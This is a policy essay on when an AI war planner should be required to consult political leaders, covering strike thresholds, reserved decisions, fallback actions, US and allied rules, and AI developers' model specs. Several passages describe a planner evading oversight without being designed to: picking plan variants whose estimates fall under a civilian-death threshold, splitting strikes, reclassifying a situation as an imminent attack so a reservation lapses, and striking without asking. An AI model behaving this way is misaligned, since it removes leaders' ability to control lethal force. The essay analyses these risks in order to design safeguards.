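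Critical information requirements specify what the staff must report, while other thresholds determine what needs approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, the *New York Times* reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved.

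A useful rule could have produced that record as easily as a formality could. Commanders may have dropped or redesigned the strikes they expected Rumsfeld to refuse, and the count of refusals would not include those strikes. The rule could also be justified even if refusals were rare. If each refusal prevented a loss of 100 points and each request used 2 points of attention, as in the fleet example, the rule would be worthwhile as long as he refused more than one strike in 50. If he refused exactly one in 50 on average, there would still be a 36% chance of 50 approvals in a row.

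Thresholds save leaders' attention by sending them only the cases that cross a set limit. They work best when people can check without the planner whether a case has crossed the limit. A rule such as "ask when you are less than 95% sure" fails whenever the planner is overconfident, which is the error the threshold is meant to catch.

Even a threshold on expected deaths depends on an estimate. Suppose the planner must ask leaders about any strike expected to kill at least 30 civilians. If a strike would kill 40 on average, and the planner's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, the estimate will fall below 30 about 16% of the time, and the planner won't ask. If the planner generates ten equally deadly versions of the strike, with independent errors, there is an 82% chance that at least one will appear to be under the limit. A planner that searches for the best plan it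 can carry out without asking will tend to find that version, even though nobody designed the planner to evade the rule.

Splitting a plan has a similar effect, since two strikes that would each kill 20 people both fall below a limit of 30 deaths. Designers can count related strikes together and have a separate system estimate the deaths. They can also set the planner's limit below the one leaders care about, which means the planner will ask them more questions.

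### Reserved decisions

US rules of engagement also assign some decisions to particular people. Commanders can ask for, or receive, added authority or restrictions through what the rules call supplemental measures. A commander may usually use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has restricted. But for some measures, officers in the field need specific permission from the president, the defence secretary or a combatant commander, who leads all US forces in a region or function. They must get it before they act, even if they are sure the answer would be yes.

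A planner under the same kind of rule would have to ask before a strike even at 99% confidence. If the confidence is warranted, the duty loses 1 point per case, because the question uses 2 points of attention and the answer is worth 1. If the true figure is 70%, the answer is worth 30 and the duty gains 28. Let f be the share of cases in which the planner is overconfident by that much. The duty pays when

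28f > 1 × (1 − f), or f > 1/29

The duty does more good than harm once overconfidence of that size occurs in more than about one case in 29. At that rate, a planner that reports 99% confidence is wrong about its leaders' aim 2% of the time instead of 1%. Telling those two error rates apart would take several hundred cases, far more than any government will have. Nobody could therefore show that the planner was accurate enough to do without the duty, which is a strong argument for imposing it.

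The result is much less favourable when leaders are busy, hard to reach or careless.

| Circumstances | Loss per case if 99% is right | Gain per case if 70% is right | Share of overconfident cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders reply at once | 1 | 28 | 3.4% |
| Leaders reply at once, but asking loses 8 points | 7 | 22 | 24% |
| Even chance of a reply, and the planner may strike if it hears nothing | 1.5 | 13 | 10% |
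| Even chance of a reply, and the planner must hold if it hears nothing | 30.7 | 7 | 81% |
| Leaders reply at once, but stop only 13.6% of unwanted strikes | 1.9 | 2.1 | 47% |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands. If leaders approve out of habit and catch only 5% of unwanted strikes, a duty to ask them is never worthwhile. Reserving a decision is useful only if whoever receives the question examines it.

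The fourth row's case against the strictest kind of reservation, where silence means no, depends on scoring a wider war at −100. If the war were twenty times worse, at −2,000, the same rule would lose 11.7 points when the planner's confidence was warranted and gain 577 when the true figure was 70%. It would then produce a net gain even if the planner was overconfident in only 2% of cases. Governments therefore have good reason to reserve decisions that could lead to catastrophe, even where a reply is unlikely, and much less reason to reserve routine ones.

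Someone also has to recognise when a case falls in the reserved category. US commanders don't need extra authority to defend their units against an actual or imminent attack. If the planner classes the missiles near the fleet as an imminent attack, a rule that reserves "offensive strikes" for leaders no longer applies. The planner could then start the war even if it was certain of the leaders' aims and obeyed every rule. More specific wording would help, such as reserving for leaders any strike on the enemy's territory before the enemy has fired.

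A rule that reserves a decision for leaders can be a written procedure or can be built into the machine. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly find and track targets on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision to attack. Just Security cites the drone as an example of how what a weapon does depends on policy as well as engineering. A written procedure is easier to correct than a built-in limit, but it is also easier to waive, so a lock that needs a code from the leaders is probably better for the few gravest decisions.

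### A fallback action for each case

If leaders fix the fallback action in advance, the planner doesn't have to guess what their silence means, and they know what will happen if nobody can reach them.

No single fallback suits every case. In the version of the fleet example where the planner is 70% confident and can also withdraw the ships, asking uses 2 points of attention and has an even chance of getting an answer worth 48. Asking is worth 39 if the planner withdraws when no answer arrives, 28 if it strikes and 22 if it holds. The general rule "when in doubt, hold" would therefore lose 17 points here compared with withdrawing.

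An unanswered question can also go to someone else. A September 2026 memorandum from Pete Hegseth on approving counter-drone equipment gives each approval step an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If an approver hasn't replied within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The rule covers procurement and doesn't change the rules for using the equipment. But a war planner could do the same within minutes by asking a named deputy if the first leader doesn't reply. If each independently has a 50% chance of replying, adding the deputy raises the chance of an answer from 50% to 75%. For the original fleet choice, with holding as the fallback, that raises the value of asking from 19 to 28.5 after allowing for the deputy's time.

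An enemy can exploit a fixed rule for what the AI does when leaders don't answer. If the rule is to hold, the enemy can jam the link to the leaders before moving its launchers. If the rule is to withdraw, the enemy can jam the link to make the fleet leave. If the rule is to strike, a broken cable could start a war. The Soviet Union faced an extreme form of this problem with Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which ChinaTalk's guests cite as an early mixture of automation and nuclear command. Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership, so its designers had to worry about mistaking a communications failure for the leaders' deaths.

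### What law and policy require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended leaving it undefined, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

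The directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover an AI war planner, which proposes courses of action and is not obviously a weapon system. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions would fall. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Breaking Defense reported that officials can waive most of this review for "urgent military need", and that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it.

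In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by mid-November. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A planner that struck without asking and accepted correction afterwards could meet that definition, so controllability is a weaker requirement than a duty to ask.

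The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that month with more detailed requirements. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or shut a system down, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A proposed repository of failures and near misses could be especially useful for war planners, because it would give governments some evidence of how often such systems are overconfident.

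None of this is law yet. The House passed a different defence bill in July, and the House committee's text left more to the Pentagon's discretion. A vote to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed. Committee staff were still negotiating in mid-November, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't enact a final version by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

Governments have made more explicit commitments about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge the same year. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested such a statement at the White House in 2021, defence officials found it odd that anyone would think it necessary. In the defence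 act for fiscal 2025, Congress included a weaker statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

The June 2026 memorandum removed one set of these rules by rescinding a 2024 national security memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop in nuclear weapons decisions. The new memorandum's public text contains no such prohibition, though it calls for new guidance and a classified annex.

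In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, because it was just the same sentence in each government's account of the meeting. To check it, each side would have to know how the other uses AI in its forces, and both keep that secret.

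These rules differ in whose decision they protect. Almost none of them would require the planner to ask political leaders in the fleet example, where the strike is conventional.

| Rule | Who has to decide | Must leaders decide on the fleet strike? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | No |
| 2022 US nuclear pledge | The president, with humans at the critical steps | No |
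| Senate bill | Commanders and operators, with AI barred from nuclear launch decisions | No |
| 2024 US–China statement | A human of unspecified rank | No |
| US rules of engagement | Whoever the rules name | Only if they reserve that kind of strike |

Allied standards have the same gap. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility, and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A lieutenant could satisfy any of these standards. In Erskine's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks recommends something closer to a reserved decision. She wants defence officials to urge senior leaders to give clear instructions on whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous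 systems, and by what standards.

Written guidance also needs people to apply it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that helps teach the principles had filled 3 of its 10 posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, which suggests that a duty to ask political leaders should be a formal order.

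### What AI developers tell their models to do

Some AI companies publish rules for when a model should stop and check with a person. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model working on its own to stay within an agreed scope. The scope covers which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop for clarification or approval. It must also include a limit after which the model stops unless someone renews its authority.

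Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and suggests that the model ask a question while continuing with other work, or make choices that people can reverse. But it calls for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This reasoning resembles a value-of-information calculation, and is similarly unreliable if the model is overconfident about what people want.

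Both documents are written for general use, so the person a model would ask is a user or the business that deployed it. For a war planner, that person would normally be a staff officer. A company may train a specialised military model under different rules.

The US government is trying to limit how far a supplier's rules can restrict its forces. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated with measures that Liang calls unprecedented. Under the June memorandum, no company may be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. None of this forbids a model to pause and ask. But a government that wants its planner to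 consult leaders would be unwise to rely on a supplier's general rule, because the next contract might remove it.

### Firm rules or discretion

Firm rules have an advantage over a planner's judgement because they still apply when the planner is wrongly confident that it needn't ask. Leaders also know which questions to expect. An inquiry can later check whether the planner asked, which is much easier than checking whether its 99% confidence was reasonable. Deeks adds a diplomatic argument, that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. If she is right, a mistaken strike might be easier to contain if a president ordered it than if an AI planner did.

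The case for discretion starts with the harm that a late or mistaken refusal can do. In 2009, enemy fire surrounded a group of Americans at Ganjgal, in Afghanistan. First Lieutenant Michael Johnson, who was among them, radioed the coordinates of the enemy positions and asked for artillery. Commanders at an operations centre on base refused. Amore (2013), in *Rules of Engagement*, argues that the rules and a misapplication of the law of armed conflict contributed to the deaths of American troops there. The case shows how badly a decision can go when the person with authority is far away and sees less than the person asking. It is weaker evidence against rules as such, because by Amore's account commanders could lawfully have granted the request.

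An adversary that learns what triggers a duty to ask can exploit it. Suppose the planner must consult leaders before it strikes anything within 20 kilometres of a neutral country's border. The enemy moves its launchers to the border, where the planner has a one-in-three chance of getting an answer in time and must hold if it doesn't. For a planner that is rightly 95% sure, the move cuts the expected value from 52 to 17. Armed forces keep many of their rules of engagement secret partly for this reason, and leaders could also change the triggers from time to time. But an enemy can still learn a lot by watching what provokes a response.

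Officials who think the rules are too slow will also press to loosen them. In his counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. He requires a signed explanation for every refusal but, as reported, not for every approval. The same rule in a war planner would make it easier for a tired leader to approve a request than to refuse it. Requiring a one-sentence explanation for either answer would take a little more time and remove that bias. If leaders had to name the aim that a strike served, their approval would also give the planner more information than a bare yes.

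Rules can be combined with discretion if the planner may ask more often than the rules require but never less. For example, it could ask whether leaders knew of a reason to wait, such as a secret agreement with the enemy, even if no rule called for the question. But it could not skip a question reserved for leaders, even if it thought it already knew the answer.

One-way discretion would not have helped the men at Ganjgal, who needed somebody to act without further permission. A government could add an exception for forces already under fire, since that is easier to verify than an attack the planner believes is imminent. But in the fleet example, the planner would still need leaders' permission until the first missile was in the air, and waiting for it would put the ships at risk.
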